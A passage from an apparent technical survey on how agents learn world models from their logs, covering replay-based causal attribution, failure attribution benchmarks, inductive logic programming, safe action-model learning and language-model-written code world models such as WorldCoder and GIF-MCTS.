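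*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses this kind of replay to produce a benchmark's correct answers. Scratch is a visual programming language in which people make small games and animations. Lin and Zhang run Scratch projects on a fixed version of the software with a fixed random seed, so they can replay any moment exactly as it happened or with a change. In one example, the player presses the right arrow, a basket moves and catches an apple, the score rises, and a penguin changes costume. A learner that saw only this might wrongly conclude that the right arrow changes the penguin's costume. In a replay with the basket further left, the same key press moves the basket but the penguin's costume stays the same. In another, an apple falls into a stationary basket and the penguin changes costume without any key press.

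The replay also has to restore what the screen doesn't show, such as this game's score, which triggers a new level when it reaches 10.

When chance affects the outcome, the learner has to repeat the test many times, varying the random seed, and compare how often each outcome occurs. If it replays step 5 with the original seed, the goblin will hit every time, and the learner may conclude that goblins never miss.

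Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies the idea to language-model agents, whose choices vary from run to run. The method returns to one step of a failed run, has the agent choose again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times. Because the agent also makes its later choices again, a harmless step can seem to matter. Suppose an agent picks up a coin and then decides whether to enter a fire, which it does half the time. If it restarts from the coin, it will avoid the fire in about half the reruns. Restarting from the decision about the fire gives the same result, while restarting any later always ends with the agent burned. Shah blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision to enter the fire.

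A learner of world models can avoid much of this problem by repeating the agent's recorded actions instead of letting the agent choose again. But the learner may still miss causes that only work together. If an outcome requires two bad steps, undoing either one prevents it, so each step seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a step's average contribution across all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial problem, two joint causes received estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about 0.

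Many environments can't be restored to an earlier state. An agent can't unsend an email, which is why Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Robots have a similar problem, because nobody can put every object in a kitchen back exactly where it was.

### Asking a language model, and blaming steps for failure

It takes less work to give a language model the record and ask it for the cause. In a related test from Lin and Zhang's benchmark, a model receives a starting state, a sequence of actions and a possible event, and has to predict whether the event will occur and identify the chain of rules that would produce it. Seven models, including Opus-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered 120 cases, half of which contained the event. The models predicted the event in only 12 of their 840 answers (1.4%). Ten of those predictions were right, but no model gave a fully correct chain. The models scored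 between 50% and 52.5%, while always answering "no event" would have scored 50%.

This is a harsh test of attribution because the models had to predict the event, whereas a learner with a log has already seen it happen. Lin and Zhang's main experiments also hide the program, without which an exact chain of rules may be nearly impossible to guess. Still, excessive caution doesn't explain all of the models' errors. In a separate test of what would happen after a specified change, Kimi-K3 was the best at predicting outcomes that did change, but recognised only 37% of the cases in which the outcome stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognised all of the unchanged cases but did much worse on the changed ones.

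Much of the recent work on agents' logs asks which step made a task fail. This is *credit assignment*, and it differs from explaining a change in the state. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, expresses the credit for an event $e$ in a run $\tau$ as

$$\Delta U(e) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

where $U$ measures how well the run achieved its goal, and the second term is the result of rerunning it with the event removed or neutralised. Suppose an agent walks through a fire to fetch a coin and so completes its quest. Credit assignment gives that step a single positive score. A world model has to record separately that the agent gained a coin and that it lost 10 health, because on another day the agent may have only 10 health left. Credit also depends on what the agent does next. If it would have found another coin anyway, the step may deserve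 no credit at all, but the fire burned it just the same.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) hold a step responsible for a failed run if at least one of three proposed replacements for it makes the run succeed. Their method found such a repair for 555 of 1,299 failures. The repaired step may not be the one that went wrong, because a well-chosen later step can make up for an earlier mistake. They also reran only the programming tasks. For arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, the method predicted how the altered run would have ended. These predictions may be good enough for repairing an answer, but a learner can't use them as evidence about how an environment works, because they already rely on a model of that environment.

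Methods that only read the log have improved, but they still often pick the wrong step. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, early methods found the decisive step about 14% of the time. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% on the algorithm-generated part of the benchmark and 29.3% on the hand-crafted part. Logs from single agents seem much easier. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests on a newer version of the benchmark because methods already score close to the maximum on them.

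High scores of this kind may be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 runs had such a step, and naming the last step in those runs did little better than chance. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the failure was assigned to the end of the run by convention. Those runs contain no harmful action for a learner to find.

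## Generalising single cases into logical rules

Suppose the agent has correctly attributed its loss at step 3 to the fire and its loss at step 4 to the lava. It now has two facts, "fire damages" and "lava damages", but neither applies to a hot stove. To predict the effect of a new object, the agent needs a rule about some property that the object shares with fire and lava.

### Hot things or red things

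Fire and lava are both hot and both red, so at least four hypotheses explain the damage. In logic programming notation, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and X stands for any object.

```
damages(fire).  damages(lava).     % the list
damages(X) :- hot(X).              % the hot rule
damages(X) :- red(X).              % the red rule
damages(X) :- hot(X), red(X).      % the hot-and-red rule
```

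They fit the log equally well, but differ on the iron plate and the carpet.

| Hypothesis | White-hot iron plate | Red carpet |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Harmless | Harmless |
| The hot rule | Harmful | Harmless |
| The red rule | Harmless | Harmful |
| The hot-and-red rule | Harmless | Harmless |

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that searches for rules like these. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, set out the task. The learner receives background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, and looks for a set of rules $H$ that meets two conditions:

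$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". The first condition, completeness, requires the rules to cover every positive example. The second, consistency, requires them to imply none of the negative ones. In our case, the background knowledge consists of the four facts about what is hot and what is red, and the positive examples are the two facts about damage. Step 2 supplies a negative example, since the coin did no harm. Without it, "everything damages" would pass as well. (Generalising too far can lose the cause altogether. Heavy rainfall causes flash floods, but as Zheng, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Abstract Event Causal Rules*, point out, "weather condition" doesn't.)

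All four hypotheses meet both conditions, so the definition doesn't determine which one to use. Most systems break ties by preferring the shortest hypothesis. This removes the hot-and-red rule, which has an extra condition, and also the list if the system counts separate statements. But the hot rule and the red rule are equally long. Length also depends on the vocabulary. If the agent had thermometer readings instead of the word "hot", the hot rule would become "the object has a temperature, and that temperature is above 60 degrees", and the red rule would be shorter.

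A deeper problem with preferring short rules is that most ILP systems rely on a version of Occam's razor that is provably false if taken literally. According to this version, the simpler of two rules with equal errors on the training data will probably do better on new cases. Cropper and Dumančić, following Pedro Domingos, separate it from a weaker version that few people dispute, which is that the simpler of two rules is better if both will do equally well on new cases.

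The rule a learner finds can depend as much on the direction of its search as on the data. A top-down learner starts with the rule "everything damages", which wrongly covers the coin, so it adds a condition. Either "hot" or "red" fixes the error, and a learner that stops at its first success returns whichever it tried first. A bottom-up learner starts with every recorded property of each example and keeps the ones the examples share. Fire and lava are both hot and red, so its rule requires both properties. Two sound algorithms can therefore learn from the same log and make different predictions about the iron plate.

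A designer can use background knowledge to determine which rule is learned. If they expect heat to matter, they can leave "red" out of the vocabulary so that the learner can't write the red rule. But this comes close to putting the answer in by hand, and it would be the wrong answer in a game whose makers mark dangerous objects in red. Including every property that might matter enlarges the space of hypotheses, and Cropper and Dumančić report that too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse.

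More negative examples are a better remedy. A harmless red carpet would eliminate the red rule, but the log contains no such example, since the coin is neither hot nor red. The other three hypotheses would still survive, and only a hot object that isn't red could separate the hot rule from the rest. The agent could look for such an object, but it might lose 10 health testing it.

### Learning when an action works

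So far the question has been what a step does to the agent, and the step itself always succeeded. Other actions, such as opening a door, work only under certain *preconditions*. Classical action-model learners infer preconditions and effects from a log of successful actions. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, base their method on three inferences from each recorded step:

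1. A literal that was false before the action is not a precondition.
2. A literal that is false after the action is not an effect.
3. A literal that is true after the action and was false before it must be an effect.

Their algorithm, SAM, starts with the most cautious model possible. Every literal about the action's own arguments is a precondition, including contradictory pairs such as "wooden" and "not wooden", and the action has no effects. SAM then goes through the log, using the first inference to delete preconditions and the third to add effects. The second is unnecessary because the list of effects starts empty.

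Here is a small example, in which an agent opens three doors.

| Use | Key in hand | Door wooden | Key rusty | Door barred | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Key in hand, wooden, rusty, not barred |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Key in hand, wooden, not barred |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Key in hand, not barred |

Each door was shut before the action and open afterwards, so the learner also records "shut" as a precondition and "open" as an effect. Because the rule is lifted, all three doors contribute to it.

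Juba and colleagues prove that the learned model is *safe*, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the real environment also permits it and the outcome matches the model's prediction. Any plan that works in the model will therefore work in reality. SAM never deletes a real precondition, because it deletes a literal only after seeing the action succeed without it. It can miss an effect, but its predictions will still be correct. Suppose that opening a door also lights the lamp above it, but the lamp was already lit on all three occasions. The learner won't list "lamp lit" as an effect, but it will keep it as a precondition. The model therefore only permits opening a door when the lamp is already lit, and correctly predicts that the lamp will be lit afterwards.

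The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, and the agent must see the whole state. The preconditions must be a plain list of literals, and the effects must not depend on circumstances. Each argument of an action must be a different object. The vocabulary must also cover everything that affects an action's outcome. If it had no word for bars, for example, the learner would treat a barred door like any other and send the agent to it.

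### What safety costs

A safe model can be far too cautious. After the second door, the agent would have refused to open an iron door, even though it could have opened it. Juba and colleagues show that no other safe model consistent with the same log permits more actions, so even a better algorithm would need more data or more assumptions to remove this caution.

They also calculate how much data is enough. Let $q$ be the share of new problems that we are willing to leave unsolved, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of getting a worse model than that. The learner then needs at most

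$$m = \frac{1}{q}\left(2N\ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

recorded runs, where $N$ is the number of ways to apply the vocabulary's relations to the arguments of each action, summed over all actions. The $\ln 3$ appears because a precondition can require a literal, require its opposite or ignore it, and the 2 because effects have the same three options. The number of objects in the world doesn't appear. For a toy delivery problem with a truck and packages, Juba and colleagues take $N = 6$ and get 324 runs for $q = \delta = 5\%$. (This seems to count locations for trucks but not for packages. Counting both gives $N = 8$ and 412 runs.)

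The formula assumes that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones, so an agent that moves to a different kind of problem may solve hardly any of them. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, so any plans the agent does find will still work if the environment's rules stay the same.

In practice SAM needed much less data than the formula allows. It recovered the true model from a single run in 11 of 12 standard planning domains, and from two runs in the other. The test was favourable, because a planner that already had the true model produced the runs, and Juba and colleagues stopped the learner when its model matched the true one. The domains are also easy. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) found that new successful steps stopped appearing after the second problem in their own benchmarks, and they gave the actions extra arguments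 to make the task harder.

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends this cautious method to numeric preconditions such as "energy is at least 15". It permits an action only when the current values lie within the region enclosed by the values at which the action has succeeded. If an agent has jumped a gap with 20 units of energy and with 50, it may jump with 35 but not with 60.

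Failed attempts can help to show which preconditions are necessary. SAM learns only from successes, whereas Aineto and Scala keep track of all the models that fit the log by storing the most cautious and the most permissive ones. The permissive model starts with no preconditions. Suppose the agent tries the third door again without a key, and it stays shut. Of the preconditions that remain in the cautious model, only "key in hand" was false, so it must be necessary and is added to the permissive model. It is still unknown whether bars matter.

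A plan from the cautious model will work. If the permissive model yields no plan, none exists, and the agent can stop looking. When the two models match, the learner knows it has found the true rule, provided its assumptions hold. If no model fits the log, either the log contains errors or the vocabulary can't express the true rule, but the learner can't tell which from this failure alone.

Under the same approach, the best safe model keeps only the predictions that all consistent models share. The hot rule and the red rule make different predictions for both the iron plate and the carpet, so a safe agent would not step onto either.

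Other action-model learners do not guarantee safety, but they can learn from logs that record less. ARMS (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) does not need the states between the start and the end of a run. According to *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), it treats learning as a MAX-SAT problem, a search for the model that satisfies as many weighted constraints as possible. LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013) needs no states at all. It uses only the names of the actions and of the objects involved to work out the stages that each kind of object goes through. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024) presents a successor, SIFT, which uses the same input and has stronger theoretical guarantees.

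### Trading certainty for tolerance

Strict elimination has trouble with noise. If a camera fails to see the key once while the door opens, SAM deletes "key in hand" for good, and its model is no longer safe. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, replace elimination with a score. Their method, OHCAM, also learns effects that depend on circumstances and effects on objects that the action doesn't mention. For instance, wiping a plate with a dirty sponge makes it dirtier, and wiping a plate with a can on it knocks the can off. The score of a hypothesis $h$ is

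$$L(h) = |C_h|\log\alpha + (FP_h + FN_h)\log\epsilon$$

where $|C_h|$ is the number of conditions in the rule, $FP_h$ counts the effects that it predicted but that didn't happen, and $FN_h$ counts the effects that it missed. Both $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative, and every condition and every error lowers the score. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, one more condition costs as much as about 2.5 errors, so it has to remove at least three errors to be worth adding. One misread image then does little damage. The hot rule and the red rule still tie exactly, since each has one condition and no errors.

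The search starts with rules that have no conditions and adds conditions one at a time. Extra conditions can remove false predictions but can't recover missed effects. So if a rule would still score too low with all its false predictions removed, the search can skip every longer version of it.

Jewett and colleagues compared OHCAM with Conditional-SAM, from *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024). Conditional-SAM extends the safe approach to effects that depend on circumstances. Each method learned from 100 actions. The table shows the average share of harder test tasks each method then solved.

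| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

Jewett and colleagues attribute the low scores to excessive caution, since the safe learner needs more than 100 actions to drop all the irrelevant conditions in larger domains. The comparison is imperfect because OHCAM chose its own actions while Conditional-SAM learned from expert demonstrations, although Jewett and colleagues also told Conditional-SAM how many conditions a rule could have. The scores also don't measure the benefit of safety, because a failed plan in these simulations had no consequences beyond the task. A robot carrying something breakable could do damage if its plan failed.

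### Inventing predicates

Sometimes the learner's vocabulary doesn't allow a short rule. Cropper and Dumančić give the standard example of defining "grandparent" from "mother" and "father" alone, which takes four rules with 12 literals in total, one rule for each combination of mother and father. With *predicate invention*, the system can define a new predicate, perhaps named `inv`, that covers both mothers and fathers, as our word "parent" does. It then needs only three rules with seven literals in total.

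Inventing predicates could also help the agent on the grid. Suppose it had no words for "hot" or "red", and needed six rules to record that fire and lava both damage it, burn wood and melt ice. With an invented predicate that covers fire and lava, it needs five rules, two to define the predicate and three for the effects. Each further effect then adds one rule instead of two. But the predicate only lists fire and lava, so the agent can't use it to predict what a stove will do.

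The difficulty is knowing when to invent a predicate and what to put in it, because the possibilities are endless. One way to limit them is to use *metarules*, the rule templates that Shahid and Rothe also use in AGEL-Comp. Even the predicates in a metarule are blanks. Two examples are

$$P(X,Y) \leftarrow Q(X,Z),\, R(Z,Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X,Y) \leftarrow Q(X,Y),\, R(Y)$$

The first, called "chain", links two relations through a middle object. For example, using "parent" for both $Q$ and $R$ defines "grandparent". The second, called "absorption", restricts a relation to cases where the second object has some property. A learner can only find rules that combinations of its templates can express. Cropper and Dumančić describe choosing the templates as a major unsolved problem.

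The Apperception Engine, an earlier system that Evans and colleagues published in 2021, works without such tight limits. Given a sequence of states and no background rules, it looks for a single theory that explains how each state leads to the next. The theory must also meet a *unity condition*, which requires, among other things, that chains of two-place relations such as "next to" connect the objects. Evans and colleagues argue that constraints like this are necessary for good predictions. The system searches with a constraint solver, and most solvers of this type first write out every rule for every combination of objects. A rule about pairs of cells has 10,000 cases on a 10 by 10 grid and 100 million on a 100 by 100 grid, so the approach is probably too slow for an agent that has to learn as it acts.

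### Learning and repairing rules during play

Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, use metarules to learn a model one step at a time. The model has three parts: definitions of invented predicates, rules that add literals to the state, and rules that delete them. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of literals that the rules add and $\mathcal{D}$ the set that they delete, the predicted next state is

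$$S_{t+1} = (S_t \setminus \mathcal{D}) \cup \mathcal{A}$$

Everything else stays as it was. This is the *STRIPS* convention again, and here it also saves work, because the system has to check only the changes it predicted, not the many things that might have changed but didn't.

After each action, the system compares its prediction with the result. If something changed that no rule predicted, it generalises:

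1. It takes the unexplained literal, such as "the agent is dead", and finds a metarule whose left-hand side can match it.
2. It tries to fill the right-hand side with predicates that it already knows and that hold in the current state.
3. If a blank has no match, it invents a predicate for the blank and then tries to explain *that* with another metarule. This is *recursive abduction*, where abduction means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.
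4. It stops when everything rests on known facts, or when it reaches a maximum depth.

In simplified form, two of the rules it might learn from a death in lava are

```
p5(X,Y) :- p2(X,Y), lava(Y).
add(dead) :- p5(X,Y).
```

Here `p2` is an invented predicate that means "the agent moves from X to Y", and `p5` means "the agent moves from X into lava at Y". The system also uses `p2` in its rule for ordinary movement. It keeps a registry of all invented predicates so that it doesn't invent the same one twice.

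If the model instead predicts a change that doesn't happen, the system finds the rules responsible and deletes them. Deleting them suits a deterministic world, but if goblins' attacks sometimes miss, a single miss would make the system delete a rule that is right most of the time.

The system adds every rule that its templates can build for the unexplained change, and keeps each one until it makes a false prediction. If its vocabulary included "hot" and "red", it would learn both rules from the first fire. It would then predict harm from both the carpet and the iron plate, and a planner that used these predictions would avoid both. The red rule would survive because the agent would never step onto the carpet and refute it. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest having the agent test its rules deliberately, but leave this to future work.

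They also prove that the system will find a correct set of rules if the templates can express one within the maximum depth, because it generates all candidates and never removes a correct rule for making false predictions. But the final model may also contain wrong rules that the agent hasn't yet refuted, so the proof guarantees little about predictions in new situations.

In the worst case, the work of one generalisation step grows in proportion to

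$$|\mathcal{M}| \cdot |\mathcal{P}_{typed}|^{k} \cdot D_{max}$$

$|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of metarules. $|\mathcal{P}_{typed}|$ is the number of predicates that could fill a blank, given the types of object they apply to. The exponent $k$ is the number of blanks on the right-hand side of a metarule, typically two, and $D_{max}$ is the maximum depth. With 5 metarules, 20 suitable predicates, two blanks and a depth of 3, the total is $5 \times 20^2 \times 3 = 6{,}000$. Depth multiplies the total instead of appearing as an exponent because the system stores and reuses the answers to questions it has already solved.

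The formula doesn't depend on the size of the grid, which is the main advantage over the Apperception Engine. But doubling the number of predicates to 40 would quadruple the work to 24,000, and the system may add predicates as it learns because it keeps inventing them.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested the system on Lava Crossing, a task in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. On a 10 by 10 grid, the model settled at 43 clauses by step 23. Of these, 28 defined invented predicates, 13 added literals and 2 deleted them. The two deletion rules probably correspond to the constraints that the agent can't be both alive and dead, or in two places at once. The agent failed in its first episode but reached the goal in the second and consistently after that. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural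 network, first reached the goal in episode 129 and did so reliably only from around episode 300. The learned rules also worked on a larger grid without further training.

The comparison with PPO is a poor test of how good the rule learner is. The symbolic agent received its states as ready-made literals and had a planner, while PPO had to learn a policy through a neural network for images, though its weights were pre-trained. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues expected a logical learner to win on a grid. A comparison with another symbolic learner, such as OHCAM, would have been more informative.

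The evidence also comes from one task, which is deterministic and fully visible. People chose the metarules, assigned types to the basic predicates and supplied relations such as adjacency. The larger grid tests whether the rules apply to new positions, but not whether the agent has learned which properties of lava make it hazardous. Testing that would require a second hazard that shares only some of lava's properties.

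## Writing the rules as a program with a language model

SAM and the metarule learner write their rules in a fixed logical form. A learner can instead have a language model write the rules in Python, then check them against the log for mistakes.

### Propose, check, revise

In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a language model proposes a program, and ordinary code runs the history check on it. The system then shows the language model the first error or first few errors, each with the state, the action, the prediction and the real result. The language model revises the program, and the process repeats until no errors remain or the budget runs out.

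Suppose a language model starts work on the six-step log with only the fire rule. This function returns just the change in health to keep the code short.

```python
def health_change(cell, goblin_near):    # program A
    if "fire" in cell:
        return -10
    return 0
```

The history check finds errors at steps 4 and 5. The system returns the first one, where stepping onto lava reduced health by 10 but the program predicted no change. In the first round, the language model changes the condition to `"fire" in cell or "lava" in cell`. This program, B, predicts every step correctly except step 5, where the cell is empty and a goblin stands beside it. In the second round, the language model adds a rule for goblins.

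```python
def health_change(cell, goblin_near):    # program C
    if "fire" in cell or "lava" in cell:
        return -10
    if goblin_near:                      # fixes step 5, breaks step 6
        return -10
    return 0
```

C predicts step 5 correctly but wrongly predicts a loss at step 6, which A and B got right. The check therefore has to cover the whole log after every revision, not just the step that prompted it.

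The next repair could go wrong too. If the language model puts `if "coin" in cell: return 0` at the top of the function, it fixes step 6 but breaks step 3, where the coin is in a fire. If it changes the goblin condition to `goblin_near and "coin" not in cell`, the program predicts all six steps correctly and the loop stops. The program then still contains the doubtful rule that coins protect against goblins, because the check requires exact predictions, which rules out any program in which goblins sometimes miss.

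Programs B and C both get five of the six steps right, but C needs only one small edit, while B still needs a whole rule. So the share of correct steps is an imperfect guide to which program to revise next.

### WorldCoder and optimism

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write two Python functions. The transition function $\hat{T}$ predicts the next state. The reward function $\hat{R}_c$ takes a goal $c$, written in English, and returns the reward for a transition and whether the goal has been reached. The environment must be deterministic, and the agent receives each state as a ready-made list of objects with positions and properties such as "locked".

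The program has to meet two requirements. It must fit the data, which means that for every recorded step in the log $D$,

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = s' \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{R}_c(s,a,s') = (r,d)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $d$ is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise. The second requirement, *optimism*, is that at least one plan leads to a reward under the model. Starting from the episode's first state $s_0$, there must be actions $a_1, \dots, a_\ell$ such that

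$$s_i = \hat{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{R}_c(s_{\ell-1}, a_\ell, s_\ell) = (r, 1) \ \text{ with } r > 0$$

Without the optimism requirement, an agent that has never earned a reward could fit its log perfectly with a program that never gives one, leaving the planner without a reward to plan towards. The requirement forces the language model to guess how the agent might earn a reward. If the goal is "open the door with the key", the first guess might be a reward for touching the key. The agent goes to the key and gets no reward. The log now contains a counterexample to the guess, but the agent has reached the key it needs. The requirement also makes the agent respond to new instructions, because a goal without a reward function violates it and triggers a revision.

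Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with an optimal planner and a program that meets both requirements will reach the goal within

$$\text{diameter} \times (K + 1)$$

actions, provided the true rules are among the programs it can write. The diameter is the largest number of actions needed to get from any state to any other. $K$ is the size of the largest set of transitions in which a program could get any one wrong while getting all the others right. The idea of the proof is that each plan either reaches the goal or reveals a new error, and at most $K$ such errors are possible. With a diameter of 20 and $K = 9$, the limit is 200 actions.

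The theorem is probably not very informative about unrestricted Python. A program can store a whole log as a list with one wrong entry, so $K$ may be as large as the number of possible transitions. The diameter is also infinite if some mistakes can't be undone. WorldCoder learns quickly in practice because the language model proposes sensible programs, which the theorem doesn't account for.

The agent takes at least ten actions before it writes its first program. After that it plans with the program, except for a random action 5% of the time, and revises it whenever either requirement fails. An algorithm called REx chooses which earlier program to revise. It gives each program a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters

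$$\alpha = 1 + 5h, \qquad \beta = 1 + 5(1-h)$$

where $h$ is the share of checks the program passes. REx draws a random number from each distribution and revises the program with the highest draw. Counting only the log, the average draw is 0.62 for program A and 0.74 for B and C. Each unsuccessful revision adds 1 to $\beta$, so after two failures the average for C falls to 0.57 and A becomes the likelier choice of the two. The search can therefore return to an earlier program instead of patching the same one indefinitely.

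In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a usable model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 surely knew Sokoban already, but an agent that asked it for each move solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters, including the unusual rule that a teleporter switches off when a box is on it.

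Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent, but the agent never succeeded without it in ALFWorld's household tasks. Tang and colleagues also had to help the planner in ALFWorld by adding a partial reward for states whose descriptions share words with the goal.

These results are from 2024. Courtis and colleagues have since reported that OPINE-World needs fewer actions than WorldCoder in both Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks that Tang and colleagues also used to test WorldCoder.

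### GIF-MCTS and the gap between accuracy and planning

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea at about the same time, for a learner that works from a fixed log. The learner receives an English description of the environment and, in most cases, ten recorded runs, half with random actions and half moderately successful.

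Their method, GIF-MCTS, searches over code edits with *Monte Carlo tree search*. This technique explores a tree of options by spending most of its attempts on branches that have scored well, while sometimes trying neglected ones. Each branch here is one of three kinds of edit:

- **Generate:** the language model keeps the opening lines of a program and writes the rest afresh.
- **Improve:** the language model sees the whole program and a transition it got wrong, explains the error and rewrites the code.
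- **Fix:** the language model sees the error message from a program that crashed, and has up to three attempts to repair it.

WorldCoder writes one program from scratch and then revises it repeatedly, so a poor early choice may remain in every later version. GIF-MCTS has a "generate" edit that lets it start again from any point. Its "fix" edit is for sound programs that score zero because of a typo. GIF-MCTS gives these programs a temporary score so that the search doesn't discard them.

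Dainese and colleagues score a program by its accuracy over $N$ recorded transitions, with equal weight on the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended:

$$A = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}'_i = s'_i] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{r}_i = r_i] + \mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i = d_i]\Big)$$

Each bracket counts 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model can score high and still be useless for planning. Suppose an agent reaches the goal on the last of 100 steps and earns its only reward there. A program that predicts every state correctly but has no rule for reaching the goal scores 99.3%, yet a planner that uses it has no reward to look for. Dainese and colleagues also attribute much of the gap they found between accuracy and success to missed endings. In a simplified game about fighting monsters, a model with 71% accuracy achieved 31% of the possible improvement over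 random play, and only a perfect model achieved all of it.

GIF-MCTS beat its developers' own version of WorldCoder's code search across their 18 control problems. The comparison did not test exploration, because both methods used the same recorded runs. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) later outperformed both methods on the same benchmark. In the results below, all three methods used GPT-4.1-mini, and return is scaled so that random play scores 0 and a planner with the true environment scores 1.

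| Method | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Agent2World | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

With discrete actions, accuracy hardly changed but return rose considerably. Agent2World has one language-model agent search the web for missing details, another write the code, a third write tests for it and a fourth try to play in the resulting simulator. The fourth can find faults such as a goal that no sequence of actions reaches. Removing the agent that writes tests reduced performance the most, cutting the return for discrete actions by 0.45. Because these agents work from the description and the web, not from a log, Agent2World is better evidence that language models can turn descriptions into programs than that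 they can learn rules from experience. Continuous physics remained hard for all three.

### When the learner also gets the rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. For each recorded move, their system created tests of the predicted state, the reward, the legal moves and what each player sees. The language model revised its program until every test passed or it had used 500 calls.

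The language model wrote programs that passed every test for five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess. This took an average of two calls for Connect Four and about 17 for backgammon. The programs were at least 99.9% accurate on 10,000 new transitions.

Card games are harder because a planner needs to guess what the other players hold. The language model therefore also writes an *inference function*, which takes what a player has seen and produces a possible full history of the game, including the hidden deals. If the log never includes the hidden cards, the learner can only check a guessed history by replaying it in the game program and comparing the result with what the player saw. This check can be too easy to pass on the training records. In a bargaining game, the function passed on all of them but on only 67% of new cases.

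The method failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring in several stages. After 500 calls, the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong, even when the training records showed every card.

Lehrach and colleagues report that planning with these programs beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Many of the wins were forfeits, in which Gemini tried an illegal move or failed to produce a valid one, including all 200 wins at backgammon and 189 of 200 at the chess variant. The players received no list of legal moves, which gave the code an advantage because it could work them out. Connect Four is better evidence of stronger play, since only 3 of the 200 wins were forfeits. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited almost every game, but the learned program also forfeited 94% of its games against a planner with the true rules.

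An agent can also play badly with a program that passes all its tests. The program for Hand of War, a new card game, passed every training test and was 98% accurate on new transitions, but the agent using it lost to a random player more often than it won. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies this kind of failure.

### Do coding agents need a maintained program?

By 2026, a general coding agent could write, run and debug a world model in one long session, without a separate algorithm to choose among revisions. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested which parts of this design mattered by comparing four versions. The first only had to keep a written description of the rules.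 The second also had to maintain a program, the third was also prompted regularly to simplify it, and the fourth also had tools to check whether it matched the history exactly. All four could write short scripts.

The table shows scores, out of 100, for completing levels in few actions compared with people. "High" and "extra high" refer to how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With history check |
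|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

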